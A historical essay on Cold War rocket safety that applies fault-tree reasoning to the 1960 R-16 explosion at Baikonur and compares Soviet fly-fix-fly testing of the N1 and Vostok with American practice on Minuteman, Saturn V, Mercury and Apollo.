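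Hazard analysis probably deserves the most credit in the Minuteman programme, where engineers used it from early on to study the risk of accidental launches. Its effect is hard to measure because nobody can know how many such launches would have happened without it. Leveson, who argues for system safety, shows convincingly what the older approach missed, but she does not compare similar missiles developed with and without system safety.

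She does describe a later case in which managers cut back the safety work. In 1999 a Titan IV rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit, at a cost of more than $1.2 billion. The programme office had decided it could reduce system safety work during operations, and its risk analysis considered only problems from previous launches. One cause of the loss was a wrong number in the rocket's software, a danger the analysts had rated as low because it had never caused trouble before.

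## Would hazard analysis have prevented the R-16 explosion?

Brezhnev's investigators concluded that the managers at Baikonur had made decisions without thorough analysis. Drawing a fault tree for the explosion is one way to judge how much analysis could have helped. The method did not yet exist in October 1960. Ericson's training course *Fault Tree Analysis* (2000) credits it to H. Watson of Bell Laboratories, the American telephone company's research arm, who worked on it with A. Mearns in about 1961 to assess the safety of the Minuteman missile's launch control system for the US Air Force. The IEEE, an international engineers' association, dates the method to 1962 in its own *Fault Tree Analysis*, because Bell Laboratories reported on its study that year. But Soviet engineers already had the logic and the knowledge of the machine needed to draw a simple tree.

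### AND gates and OR gates

An analyst puts one unwanted event at the top of a fault tree and works down through its immediate causes, then their causes. Any one of the causes under an OR gate is enough to produce the event above it, while an AND gate requires all of them.

Bell's analysts explained this with a household water heater, in a text reprinted in Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, which set out the work for a later version of Minuteman. The unwanted event is a burst hot-water tank (F). The tank bursts only if its relief valve fails to open (A) and the heating fails to switch off. The heating can fail in three ways: the temperature sensor does not trigger the controller (B), the controller does not work the gas valve (C), or the gas valve does not close (D). If multiplication stands for "and" and addition for "or", the whole tree becomes one line:

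F = A × (B + C + D)

Conditions under an AND gate can begin at different times, as long as they all exist at once. If the heating sticks on while the relief valve still works, water floods the basement and somebody notices. If the relief valve has already failed, there is no flood for anyone to notice, and the tank bursts when the heating sticks on.

A fault tree can also include events in which nothing breaks. Ericson uses the term "command fault" for a part that works correctly but at the wrong time, such as a bridge that opens because someone pressed the button by accident. Analysts also include normal events, such as switching on the power, with a probability of 1 or 0. The R-16 tree needs both, because the valve, the sequencer and the engine all seem to have worked as their designers intended.

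### A tree for the R-16

The unwanted event (E) is ignition of the second-stage engine on the pad. It requires propellant in the tanks (P), burst membranes (M), onboard power (B) and a command that reaches the start valve. The command reaches the valve only if something sends it (C) and there is no working circuit to block it (N).

E = P × M × B × N × C

| Condition | How it came about |
|---|---|
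| P: propellant in the second-stage tanks | The crew filled them on 23 October |
| M: second-stage membranes burst | The crew burst the fuel membranes about an hour before the explosion; the oxidiser membranes had also burst |
| B: onboard power on | The crew had switched on the batteries |
| N: no circuit to block a command | The designers had left one out, or the crew had already removed the interlocks |
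| C: command to the start valve | The sequencer sent it at 18:45, on its way back to zero |

By the evening of 24 October the first four conditions all equalled 1, so the equation reduced to E = C, meaning that any command to the start valve would light the engine.

That command could come from several places, so C has an OR gate below it. A short circuit or an error in the control panel could have sent it, and the crew had seen both kinds of fault in other parts of the missile on 23 October. The command actually came from the sequencer, which passed through the start position as it returned to zero. Somebody reset the sequencer deliberately, so the command was not improbable.

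An analyst who considered only the number of conditions needed for ignition could have missed the danger. Engineers often drop combinations of many events from a large fault tree, because multiplying several small probabilities gives a tiny one. If each of the five conditions had an independent chance of one in ten, the chance of ignition would be one in 100,000. But the R-16's conditions were not independent, since the countdown required the crew to fill the tanks, burst the membranes and connect the batteries. Boeing warned its contractors about a similar mistake, in which multiplying the probabilities of two branches that meet at an AND gate and contain the same event always makes the result look less likely than it is.

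### Three ways to break the tree

Because the conditions meet at an AND gate, taking away any one of them would have prevented the ignition.

The simplest measure was to reset the sequencer before connecting the batteries, as the official investigators pointed out. The sequencer would still have passed through the start position, but the valve would have had no power to open. How easy this would have been depends on which account is right. If the crew noticed the wrong position only after the batteries were on, as RussianSpaceWeb reports, they would have had to check the sequencer earlier. If the commission had planned the reset that afternoon, as the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute reports, it only had to move the reset earlier in the schedule. Either way, this measure would have dealt only with the reset, and a short circuit could still have opened the valve later.

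An interlock would have protected the crew against all of these commands, for example by keeping the start valve disconnected until the two stages separated in flight. However, an interlock that stuck would have kept the second stage from starting, and the designers were worried enough about that to include the fatal command as a backup. If the Kyiv account is right about the removed interlocks, the missile needed one that stayed in place until liftoff.

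Intact membranes would have kept the propellants away from the valve, whatever the sequencer did. The crew had to burst them before launch but could have waited until after the reset. Waiting would also have given any stray command less time to do harm. In Boeing's plan, two faults that occur at rates λ₁ and λ₂ and last for times τ₁ and τ₂ coincide at a rate of about λ₁λ₂(τ₁ + τ₂), so halving both durations halves that rate. But the crew was now bursting the membranes by hand, and waiting would have kept technicians beside the missile until shortly before launch.

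### Twenty people or two hundred

The number of people near the missile does not appear in the tree, because it has little effect on whether the engine starts. It largely decides how many people die if the engine does start:

expected deaths = chance of an explosion × people near the pad × share of them killed

Nobody knows what the chance of an explosion was that evening, but suppose for illustration that it was one in ten. According to RussianSpaceWeb, 92 of the approximately 250 people near the missile died. With Siddiqi's figure of about 200 people, the share would be a little under half, so 40 per cent is a reasonable assumption. With 200 people near the pad, the expected number of deaths is 0.1 × 200 × 0.4, or 8. With 20 people, it is 0.8. If the missile does explode, about 80 people die in the larger group and 8 in the smaller one.

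A crew of 20 would probably have been working close to the missile, so more than 40 per cent of them might have died. Even if the explosion had killed 80 per cent of them, 16 people would have died instead of 80.

With 200 people on the pad, engineers would have had to cut the chance of an explosion from one in ten to one in a hundred to get the same tenfold reduction. They would also have had to find every likely cause, not just the second-stage engine. Fuel had been leaking since the previous day. According to the Los Angeles Times, the magazine Ogonyok reported that workers had removed hatches and welded on the fully fuelled rocket, which it called one of the gravest violations of safety precautions. Sending people away would have protected them from both a welding fire and a false command, without anyone having to work out which was more likely.

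### Would analysts have found the reset?

Konoplev's bureau had designed the sequencer, so its engineers could have listed what the command at each position would do to a fuelled missile with its power on. The position that opened the start valve should have stood out. Boeing's plan called for similar work on Minuteman. The companies had to study the missile during tests and calibration as well as on alert, and look for "unsafe residual or post test effects" that faulty test equipment could leave behind. The R-16's sequencer was still in the position where a series of tests had left it, although the test equipment may have been working perfectly.

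The American studies also had gaps, and might have missed a fault like the R-16's. Boeing's analysts started from a system that was "properly connected and properly operated" and excluded human intervention from their definition of a fault. The R-16 was under repair that day, and the fatal step was a human decision. The contract for Bell's original study left out Minuteman's second and third stages, although the analysts did include some of the steering equipment on those stages because its heat could ignite them. A Soviet study with the same limits could easily have overlooked a second-stage engine.

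These were limits of early practice more than of the method, and Ericson's course covers people, instructions and timing. It also points out that a fault tree is not a complete hazard analysis. Someone first has to list the hazards and choose which ones to analyse with one.

Timing would have been a more serious problem. An analysis from the summer of 1960 would have described the planned countdown, but the crew on 24 October was following a partly improvised one. Someone would have had to check the changes that afternoon. If the Kyiv account is right, senior engineers and officers discussed the reset at their last meeting but forgot about the batteries, which is a good reason to doubt that another meeting would have helped. A written list of which parts would be full, burst or switched on at each minute of the new schedule might have helped, because the commission forgot one item that would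 have been on it.

### Would the commission have acted on a warning?

The strongest reason for doubt is that Nedelin and Yangel knew without a fault tree that a fuelled missile was dangerous, and still broke the range's rules for clearing the pad. *The Nedelin Catastrophe* says that the managers saved time mainly by ignoring the "quite sensible safety measures" then in force.

Abiin and colleagues make this kind of failure central to their explanation, which blames safety management shaped by cultural and political values. They based this view on their interpretation of interviews, published literature and a chronology of the events before the explosion. They also found that the same approach to safety continued to threaten aerospace work in the Soviet Union and other countries.

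This explains well why nobody could make the marshal leave. But a study of one accident cannot show how much difference the values made, because it does not compare the programme with a similar one that had different values. The fire near Searcy also killed workers around a fuelled missile, in a country with a very different political system. Interviews and memoirs about a famous disaster also tend to favour large explanations, because people already know the outcome. If the same approach to safety was also a threat in other countries, specifically Soviet values can be only part of the cause.

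Political pressure also explains some of the decisions better than others. Draining the missile would have meant missing the anniversary, and clearing the pad would have meant sending away the commander of the rocket forces. Moving the reset ahead of the batteries would have taken very little time and embarrassed nobody. In the Kyiv account the reset was itself a precaution, so the commission's members were willing to take at least one precaution that did not threaten the launch date. They would probably have accepted a clear warning about the order of the steps. The engine would then not have started at 18:45, but some 200 people would still have been standing beside a leaking missile.

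### The problem of hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think that an event was predictable once one knows that it happened. The R-16 tree can be criticised for this bias because it starts from the known accident and contains the causes that investigators later found. An engineer in September 1960 would have faced a long list of possible accidents, most of which never happened. In a student essay on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, Geurts cites research by Lundberg suggesting that accident investigators tend to find what they look for and then fix what they find. Brezhnev's commission may have done the same when it recommended more tests of the control system.

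A fairer test is to count only what people knew before the explosion. It was plausible that an engine could start on the ground. Bell's analysts treated ignition inside a closed silo as one of their three classes of accidental launch. Konoplev's engineers knew that the sequencer held a start command. By the night of 23 October, the commission knew that the control system had misfired twice.

None of this pointed to the reset in particular, and it is easy to be too hard on the people who overlooked it among that evening's other steps. The decision to let a crowd stay on the pad is much harder to excuse, because even without knowing how the control system would fail next, anyone could see that people without a job at the missile should leave.

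## The N1 Moon rocket, tested by flying it

The Soviet Moon rocket, the N1, grew out of plans the government approved in June 1960, four months before the R-16 exploded. It stood 105 metres tall and carried about twenty times as much propellant as the R-16. It flew four times between 1969 and 1972, and each time it failed before its first stage had finished firing.

### The test stand that Korolev gave up

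Nobody ever fired all 30 engines of the N1's first stage together on the ground, although the R-7's engines had all run together on a stand before that missile first flew. In *Rockets and People*, Chertok (2011) traces this to a government decree of September 1962, which set the N1's first flight for 1965. A draft of the decree had included a stand for the complete first stage, but Korolev agreed to leave it out. He hoped it would be enough to fire the engines one at a time on existing stands near Zagorsk, north of Moscow.

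Leonid Voskresensky, the deputy known for ignoring the rules at the R-7's pad, objected most strongly. He wanted a test stand for every stage. Gleb Tabakov, who ran the Zagorsk site and had years of experience with engine fires and explosions, agreed but saw a practical difficulty. The first stage was about 17 metres across, too large to transport, so workers had to assemble it at Baikonur. A stand at Zagorsk would have needed its own rocket factory. Building a stand at Baikonur or adapting one of the two N1 launch pads would also have taken time and money.

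Voskresensky estimated that a test stand would cost a hundred million roubles and take three to four years to build, after a year of planning. When Korolev discussed this with Chertok in December 1964, that schedule ruled out test firings before 1968, but the government wanted the rocket to fly in 1966. Korolev said he understood the benefits of a stand but could not ask for one "if we want to produce the N-1". Voskresensky told his colleagues he would have nothing more to do with the project. He died in 1965 and Korolev a few weeks later. Mishin, who had supported Korolev's decision, took over the bureau.

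In December 1966 Yuri Mozzhorin, the head of the industry's main research institute, told Ustinov and other senior officials that flight tests could not begin before 1969. He criticised the habit of testing rockets in flight as if "the number of failed launches didn't matter", and argued that more ground testing would make the whole programme cheaper. His listeners were outraged. Ustinov asked one of Mishin's deputies for his opinion, and the deputy promised to meet the official deadlines if the bureau got enough help. Chertok and two colleagues privately thought Mozzhorin was right.

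Thirty years later, Mozzhorin defended Korolev, telling Chertok that Korolev had perhaps understood the general situation better than his deputies and had wanted a flying rocket as soon as possible so that he could then propose better Moon and Mars missions. That is a reasonable political argument, but the N1 did not fly until February 1969, so a test stand ready in 1968 might not have delayed it at all. On the other hand, the builders at Baikonur were already short of money, and building a stand there could have delayed the launch pads.

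### Engines that could fire only once

Before the first flight, engineers at Zagorsk fired a full second stage once and a third stage three times. For the first stage, they relied on tests of single engines from Nikolai Kuznetsov's bureau, which had previously built aircraft engines. Korolev had turned to Kuznetsov after Glushko refused to develop large oxygen-and-kerosene engines for him.

Kuznetsov's engine could not fly after it had been fired on a test stand, so the factory delivered engines in batches of six. A military inspector chose two for firing, and if both ran well, the other four went onto a rocket without having been fired.

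If one engine in a batch of six has a hidden crack, an inspector who picks two has a one-in-three chance of choosing it. If all six have the same fault, perhaps because of an error in a drawing, any engine the inspector picks will have it. Batch sampling is therefore better at catching a mistake that affects every engine than at catching one badly made engine. Engineers in Mishin's bureau wanted to fire four engines out of every eight, which would have raised the chance of finding a single bad engine to one in two but used up one engine for each one that flew.

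A small random risk is harder still to find. Suppose every engine has a 1 per cent chance of exploding when it runs. A first stage needs engines from eight batches, so inspectors fire 16 engines:

chance that all 16 pass = 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 85 per cent

chance that all 30 work in flight = 0.99³⁰ ≈ 74 per cent

The engines would usually pass every test, yet about one flight in four would have a first-stage explosion. Firing each flight engine beforehand would catch many individual defects and give engineers far more firings to learn from, though it would not remove this kind of random risk.

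The designers planned for engine failures with an automatic monitoring system, developed in Chertok's department, that shut down a failing engine and the one opposite it. The rocket could fly with two such pairs switched off. But the system needed four or five hundredths of a second to act, and in stand tests a fire in an oxygen pump sometimes destroyed an engine in less than one hundredth.

### The four launches

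| Launch | How the flight ended | What went wrong | Changes made afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February 1969 | All engines off after 69 seconds | Fire in the tail; false signals in the monitoring system | Separate cables, better insulation |
| 3 July 1969 | Fell on the pad after 23 seconds | An oxygen pump exploded | Pump filters, wider clearances, no engine shutdown for 50 seconds |
| 26 June 1971 | Engines off after about 50 seconds | Uncontrolled roll | More powerful roll control |
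| 23 November 1972 | Exploded after about 107 seconds | Failure in the engine section; cause disputed | None flown |

Before the first launch, the commander of the range objected that the rocket and its ground equipment still had too many faults. He gave way when the managers assured him they would correct the faults. A stand for testing all the electrical systems together was not ready, because factories supplied equipment to the flight rockets first. The engineers therefore took the rocket out to the pad for these tests, then back to the assembly building for more work.

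A third of a second after lift-off, the small charges that opened the propellant valves caused an electrical spike, and the monitoring system shut down a healthy engine and the one opposite it. Vibration then broke two thin pipes leading to sensors, and the escaping gas and kerosene caught fire. When the fire burned through the cables, interference from the power supply reached the monitoring system, which shut down the other 28 engines. The rocket fell 52 kilometres away.

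Chertok believed that firing the complete first stage on a stand would have exposed these faults. He had some motive to emphasise the lack of a stand, since his own department's system had shut down the engines. But he was probably right, because a stand test would have fired the same charges and shaken the same pipes.

American intelligence agencies had expected a Soviet launch that month. According to The Space Review's *A taste of Armageddon (part 1)*, the National Security Agency reported on 21 February that the Soviets had cancelled a major space event, and the Americans did not learn of the explosion for decades. Soviet managers could prepare the next rocket without having to explain the first failure to anyone abroad.

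Vladimir Barmin, who had designed the launch pads, worried that the next rocket might lose its engines while still above them. He wanted to block all engine shutdowns for the first 15 to 20 seconds. His colleagues had no time to make the change before the launch, and after an argument Barmin agreed not to raise the issue with the State Commission. The commission therefore approved the launch without discussing the danger.

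Late on 3 July, engine number 8 exploded a quarter of a second before the rocket left the ground. The rocket rose about 200 metres, lost every engine but one, and fell back onto the pad. Barmin's measure might not have saved the pad, because the explosion had also damaged neighbouring engines.

The blast broke windows six kilometres away, and repairs to the pad took more than eighteen months. The second pad, three kilometres away, was almost undamaged. Unburned kerosene was still raining down when the launch team left its bunker half an hour later. The explosion was far larger than the R-16's, but it hurt nobody because the range had kept people away or under cover.

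Kuznetsov's engineers blamed a loose piece of metal in the oxygen pump, possibly from a sensor. Raykov, an engine specialist in Mishin's bureau, suspected that the pump's rotor had shifted and rubbed against its housing, but he told only Mishin. Two years earlier, Raykov had described tests in which engineers threw metal shavings and even nuts into a pump without harming it, which counts against the loose-metal explanation. A fault in the pump would have forced the programme to stop flying, and Mishin and Kuznetsov had together approved the engines. The investigators could address both possibilities by adding filters and widening the clearances in the pump.

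The military then raised ground testing again. Marshal Nikolai Krylov, who held Nedelin's old post, wrote that developers normally used up 20 to 60 missiles in flight tests before a design was reliable, but could not do this with a rocket as large as the N1. He asked for engines that could fire repeatedly, and for stages that could fly after a ground test without reassembly. Chertok and a colleague agreed completely and again proposed a test stand for the first stage. The bureau's acting head settled on a list of smaller changes as a compromise.

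On the third flight, in the early hours of 27 June 1971 Moscow time, the rocket began to turn about its long axis soon after lift-off. The small nozzles meant to control this could not stop it, because the twisting force was about five times what the designers had allowed for. The control system tried to shut down the engines after 14 seconds, but the new block prevented this until the 50th second, and the rocket came down 20 kilometres away. Chertok writes that without the block it would have fallen a kilometre from the pad. A test stand might not have revealed this fault so easily, because it would have held the stage still, but engineers could have measured the twisting force there if they had thought to look for it.

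The fourth rocket had small steering engines to control roll. It flew well until the six central engines shut down as planned, about 90 seconds after lift-off. About 17 seconds later, an explosion in the tail destroyed it, shortly before the first stage was due to finish firing. The rocket's designers blamed another engine pump. The engine builders argued that shutting down six engines at once had caused a pressure surge that broke the propellant lines.

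### The Saturn V

The American Saturn V had only five first-stage engines, each several times as powerful as one of Kuznetsov's. Each engine ran three times on the ground before it flew, according to Chertok, and engineers also fired the assembled stages. They could move the first stage by barge from the factory to the test stand and then to the launch site, which Soviet engineers could not do at Baikonur.

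The first Saturn V flew successfully on 9 November 1967 with all three stages live. NASA was therefore just as willing as the Soviet programme to fly a complete new rocket on its first flight, but it had done much more work beforehand. It also had losses in ground tests, where a second stage burst on a stand in Mississippi in 1966 and a third stage exploded in California in January 1967. Neither accident damaged the launch pads or destroyed a whole rocket.

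Ground firings did not reveal every fault. On the Saturn V's second flight, in April 1968, the rocket shook violently along its length, two second-stage engines stopped early, and the third stage would not restart. Engineers found that vibration had broken a thin fuel line. On the ground, frost had formed around such lines and damped the vibration, but none could form in the vacuum of space. They corrected the faults, and the third Saturn V carried three astronauts around the Moon that December.

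The Apollo programme differed in funding as well as method. It had far more money, some of which paid for the test stands. Korolev complained that the Americans were getting billions for the Saturn V while his government divided its funds among many projects.

### Was the N1 close to success?

By 1974 two more N1s were nearly ready, with a new version of Kuznetsov's engine that could be fired on the ground and then flown. The engineers had good reasons to want another launch. They had fixes for the known faults, and the last rocket had almost completed the first part of its flight. The original plan had allowed for twelve test rockets, so four losses were consistent with what the planners had expected. The R-7 missile had also failed often early on before it became reliable.

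Sceptics could point out that the second and third stages had never fired in flight, so nobody knew whether they would separate and start properly. The record was also poor even for a new rocket. If each N1 had an even chance of success, four failures in a row would happen only one time in sixteen. That calculation applies less well to a fifth rocket with different engines.

The new engines may still have had the old weakness. In October 2014 an American Antares rocket fell back beside its pad after an oxygen pump exploded in an engine of this later type, which an American company had bought and refurbished. NASA's investigators found that pump parts had rubbed together, much as Raykov had suspected in 1969. They could not determine whether the design, debris or poor workmanship was the cause. The engine was also about forty years old, so its failure is only weak evidence of how a new one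 would have performed in 1974.

The slow pace of the flights was a bigger problem. The four N1 launches were spread over 45 months, while the R-7 family had flown 54 times in a slightly shorter period. Fly-fix-fly depends on having enough trials to find one fault after another, and the N1 was too large and expensive to launch that often.

The fifth N1 probably had a better chance of success than any of the first four, mainly because engineers could test its engines before launch. Making the rocket safe enough for a crew would probably have taken several more flights and years, and the Americans had already landed on the Moon six times. In May 1974 Glushko replaced Mishin as head of the bureau and stopped work on the N1, before a fifth flight could test either side's argument.

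### Energia

Glushko's bureau went on to develop Energia, another very large rocket. This time engineers built a combined test stand and launch pad at Baikonur, much like the one the N1's engineers had discussed in the 1960s. They fired the rocket's central stage there in 1986. Energia's boosters shared their design with the first stage of a smaller rocket, Zenit, which had been flying since 1985.

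In 1962, Korolev had wanted to do something similar by first flying the N1's upper stages as a smaller rocket, but neither the military nor the government's experts supported him. Energia's designers also adopted an invention from the N1 that steered a rocket away from its pad if the controls lost power.

Energia first flew on 15 May 1987, thirty years to the day after the first R-7 launch, and the rocket worked. Its payload, a military spacecraft called Polyus, then turned too far before firing its own engine and fell into the Pacific. The second flight, in November 1988, took off from a rebuilt N1 pad and put the unmanned shuttle Buran into orbit.

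Energia's two successes are too few to establish how reliable it was, but they show that Soviet engineers could find many of a large rocket's faults on the ground when the leadership paid for the equipment and allowed enough time. The government had approved the project in 1976, eleven years before the first flight.

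## Which conditions allowed trial and error to continue

In 1962 the American armed forces began requiring their missile contractors to identify hazards in advance. In 1969 the Soviet programme launched the N1 without ever having test-fired its complete first stage on the ground. Both countries had started with fly-fix-fly, so the Soviet programme's longer reliance on it needs explaining. A condition that helps to explain the lost rockets may do little to explain the R-16 deaths of 1960, because a programme can lose many rockets without allowing a crowd on the pad.

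### Seven conditions compared

| Condition | Soviet cases | American cases | What it can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines set for political reasons | R-16, Vostok, N1 | Atlas, Titan I, Mercury, Apollo | The rushed repairs to the R-16, but not the difference between the countries |
| Secrecy towards the public | R-7, R-16, N1 | Technical details of missile failures, but usually not the failures themselves | Part of the difference |
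| Secrecy between organisations | Some of the N1's faults | Missile companies that seldom heard of one another's defects | Little |
| Rivalry between developers | R-9 and R-16; the Moon projects | Atlas and Titan I | Some of the N1's shortage of money |
| One person or body commanding a force and testing its weapon | R-16 | Atlas F, in a weaker form | The crowd on the R-16's pad, but not the N1 |
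| Rockets cheap enough to lose | R-7, but not the N1 | Redstone, Atlas and Titan I, but not the Saturn V | Why the R-7's managers could go on after so many failures |
| No stand for firing a complete first stage | N1 | None of these cases | Much of the difference between the N1 and the Saturn V |

The US Air Force was also in a hurry, building missile bases before it knew whether the missiles would fly, so haste alone cannot explain the difference. But Soviet managers often tied their deadlines to holidays, and those dates stayed fixed even if a rival slowed down. According to the later chapters of Siddiqi's history for NASA, the Party expected every enterprise to bring it a "gift" for a major anniversary. In 1965 the chief designers knew they could not land a cosmonaut on the Moon by November 1967, the fiftieth anniversary of the revolution, so they planned a flight around the Moon instead.

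Secrecy towards the public probably mattered more. American officers had to explain the Atlas F explosions to a Senate subcommittee, while nobody outside the Soviet programme could ask about the N1. Even so, those hearings cannot have led to the Air Force's first safety requirement, which predated them by two years.

Nedelin's double role helps explain why no officer cleared the R-16's pad. It does not explain the N1's limited ground testing, because in 1969 Marshal Krylov, who held Nedelin's old post, was asking for more. In the United States, Strategic Air Command also ran loading exercises on the missiles it would have to fire, and one of its squadron commanders gave the order that led to an explosion.

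The price of a rocket better explains why trial and error continued on the R-7 than why it continued on the N1. The R-7's managers could replace a lost missile within weeks. The N1's managers could launch only about once a year, but they still relied on trial and error, largely because Korolev had decided against a ground test stand for the first stage.

Several people inside the Soviet programme, including Voskresensky, Mozzhorin and Krylov, saw the danger and argued for more ground tests, but none of them could require the tests. An American military office could reject a contractor's design if the safety work was missing, although it could also ignore its own safety engineers. This power to refuse is harder to tabulate than a deadline or a test stand, but it may explain more of the difference between the two countries' programmes.

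### Two launch decisions in February 1961

In early 1961 the Soviet Union and the United States were both about to put a person into space. NASA planned to launch an astronaut on a short suborbital flight aboard a Redstone, a modified army missile. Wernher von Braun's team in Alabama was responsible for the rocket. On 31 January a Redstone carried a chimpanzee named Ham about 640 kilometres instead of the planned 470 because it accelerated too much. The Redstone on the previous flight had also accelerated too much.

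*Tests Versus Time in the Race for Space*, a chapter in NASA's history of Project Mercury, its first astronaut programme, describes the argument that followed. Von Braun's engineers listed seven major component problems, five minor ones and six difficulties with procedures. The Space Task Group, which ran Mercury, was satisfied with the repairs, and the astronauts were impatient to fly. But von Braun and his launch director, Kurt Debus, reminded the group of its own rule that nobody would fly until every responsible party was confident. In the last week of February, NASA's managers agreed to fly one more Redstone without a crew.

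Von Braun's engineers estimated an 88 per cent chance of a successful launch and a 98 per cent chance that the astronaut would survive. One extra flight could not improve these estimates much, since a rocket with an 88 per cent chance of success would usually pass anyway. But it could show whether the changes had cured the excessive acceleration. The test was also fairly cheap because NASA used a rocket meant for a later training flight and an old dummy capsule.

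The Soviet State Commission for Vostok met on 22 February. Two of the last three Vostok test flights had failed, and the new version of the spacecraft, meant for a cosmonaut, still had faults in its life-support and ejection systems. According to Siddiqi, the commission decided to launch the first of these craft in early March, before engineers had completed the ground tests or corrected all the defects, and to launch the next only after full ground testing. Siddiqi takes the decision as clear evidence that Korolev's bureau was trying to beat the Americans.

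The first craft, carrying a dog and a mannequin, flew well on 9 March, and so did the second on 25 March. Korolev was therefore hurrying a test that could lose him a rocket, a spacecraft and a dog, but not a person. The two good flights were still weak evidence of safety, because a spacecraft that failed three times in ten would complete two flights in a row about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

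NASA took a similar chance with its Atlas. The first Atlas to carry a Mercury capsule had exploded in July 1960, and investigators had never established the cause. A rocket with a thicker skin would not be ready until late March 1961. NASA and the Air Force appointed a committee of twelve engineers, who disagreed about the repair. A majority decided to strengthen a thin-skinned rocket with a steel band and fly it rather than wait for the thicker one. One of NASA's engineers wrote that they had settled their differences by discussion "rather than by manager edicts". The Atlas flew successfully on 21 February, the day before the Soviet commission met.

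When only hardware was at stake, both programmes flew early to learn sooner. They differed most clearly before a person flew, when von Braun's team could stop a launch that the group running the project wanted. On the Soviet side, Korolev was both the leading advocate of the flight and the spacecraft's chief designer, so caution had to come largely from him and his colleagues.

The delay may have kept the Americans from sending the first person into space. According to the NASA chapter *Tests Versus Time in the Race for Space*, NASA postponed the astronaut's flight to 25 April and scheduled the extra test for 28 March. If the astronaut had flown in late March, he would have reached space about two weeks before Yuri Gagarin, who orbited the Earth on 12 April. Siddiqi writes that the extra test moved the flight from 25 April to early May, in which case Gagarin would have been first anyway.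 The NASA chapter is more convincing because it follows the decision from meeting to meeting.

Von Braun's caution probably seemed less risky at the time than it does in hindsight. In late February the Americans knew that two of the last three Soviet test craft they had heard about had failed, and they thought the race had become less intense. They recognised the possible consequences of the delay only after the Soviet success of 9 March. Soviet secrecy about the coming flights may therefore have made it easier for NASA to wait, while Korolev could follow the American plans in the newspapers.

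NASA's managers knew that an astronaut's death on the first flight would be a national humiliation, which was a good reason to test the Redstone again. But publicity also encouraged NASA to disguise failures. Because an explosion could not have been hidden, three officials watching the Atlas launch carried press releases that would have presented a failure as a deliberate "overload" test.

### Khrushchev and May Day

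Korolev suggested launching the first cosmonaut in late April, in time for the May Day celebrations. Khrushchev refused and told him to choose an earlier or later date. Siddiqi assumes that Khrushchev feared a catastrophe on the holiday. The R-16 had exploded less than five months before, during preparations for an anniversary launch. Khrushchev may well have had that explosion in mind, though nobody quotes him as saying so.

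Khrushchev's refusal of a May Day launch did not slow the programme down. Korolev chose mid-April, which gave his engineers less time than May Day would have. But the refusal did remove the danger that a commission would feel bound to launch on a fixed date whatever state the spacecraft was in. Korolev still wanted to fly before the Americans, but he could have waited a few days to repair a fault.

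The commission gave up some secrecy to protect the cosmonaut. Earlier Vostok prototypes had carried explosives to destroy them if they came down abroad. A deputy head of the KGB wanted them on the crewed craft too, but gave way when everyone else at the meeting opposed him. The commission also recommended announcing the flight as soon as Vostok reached orbit, so that foreign countries could help with a rescue. A few months earlier, it had refused Korolev's request to announce the failure of an uncrewed flight.

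This restraint did not last. Viktor Yevsikov, an engineer who later emigrated, worked on the heat shield of Soyuz, the spacecraft that replaced Vostok. *Uncovering Soviet Disasters* (Oberg, 1988) quotes his recollection that four preliminary launches had revealed faults and that the Party ordered the first crewed flight anyway. He said the flight, in April 1967, was timed to celebrate "international solidarity", presumably a reference to May Day. The parachute failed and the cosmonaut, Vladimir Komarov, was killed on landing. Yevsikov had heard only rumours about who objected to the launch, but if he was right about the test flights, managers in 1967 accepted a risk to a cosmonaut that managers in 1961 had tried to avoid.

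### The death of Valentin Bondarenko

On 23 March 1961, two days before the last Vostok test flight, Valentin Bondarenko, a 24-year-old cosmonaut trainee, was on the tenth day of an isolation exercise in Moscow. The air in his sealed chamber was half oxygen, at reduced pressure. After a medical test he removed the sensors, wiped his skin with cotton wool soaked in alcohol and threw the cotton away without looking, and it landed on a hot electric plate.

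The fire spread to Bondarenko's woollen training suit. The doctor on duty needed several minutes to open the door because of the pressure difference, and Bondarenko died eight hours later. He had kept repeating that the accident was his own fault, but the people who equipped the chamber had put a hotplate and alcohol in an oxygen-rich room that nobody could open quickly. A simple hazard analysis could have found the danger. Vostok's managers took less care over this ground exercise than over the flight.

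Officials kept the death secret, and Siddiqi could not establish whether the other trainees learned of it at once or only weeks later. A cosmonaut's 1977 memoir included a friendly sketch of "young Valentin" without mentioning that he had died. In the early 1980s two Soviet emigrants, one of them a surgeon who remembered treating a burned airman, published partial accounts. The newspaper Izvestia told the story in April 1986. Oberg believes Western researchers had forced it to do so.

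Outsiders had meanwhile been judging Soviet safety from an incomplete list of deaths. In January 1986 the Los Angeles Times' *14 Deaths in U.S., Soviet Space Programs* reported that experts praised both countries' safety records, and it cited a report that called the Soviet approach to crewed flight "conservative". That may have been fair for many of the flights, but the experts could not count Bondarenko's death, and the 1960 explosion was still a state secret.

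### Could disclosure have prevented the Apollo 1 fire?

On 27 January 1967 the American astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee died in a fire in an Apollo spacecraft during a ground test. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure. According to Scientific American's *Apollo 1*, investigators found that a wire had arced near material that had been soaking in oxygen for hours. Flames filled the cabin in ten seconds, and the men were dead in less than a minute.

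Oberg argues that knowing about Bondarenko's death might have been enough to prevent the Apollo fire. Bondarenko's chamber and the Apollo cabin both contained material that burned fiercely in oxygen, and neither had a quick-opening hatch or effective firefighting equipment. The Americans could have avoided the accident without redesigning Apollo by running the test with ordinary air or with the hatch open.

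A serious weakness in the argument is that NASA already had warnings. Charles, in *Could the CIA have prevented the Apollo 1 fire?*, counts at least seven earlier oxygen fires in American test facilities. Three occurred in uncrewed tests of Apollo's life-support equipment. In 1965 a fire in a high-pressure chamber killed two Navy divers. According to RealClearHistory's *Soviet Fire That Might've Saved Apollo 1* (2017), North American Aviation, which built the spacecraft, had also advised NASA against running tests at high cabin pressure.

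Not everyone learned from the astronauts' deaths at once. Four days later, two Air Force technicians died in another chamber filled with pure oxygen. Charles also points out that NASA ignored publicly known Soviet lessons. After three cosmonauts died in 1971 when their cabin lost air, Soviet crews began wearing pressure suits for launch and landing. Space shuttle crews did not do so regularly until after the loss of Challenger in 1986.

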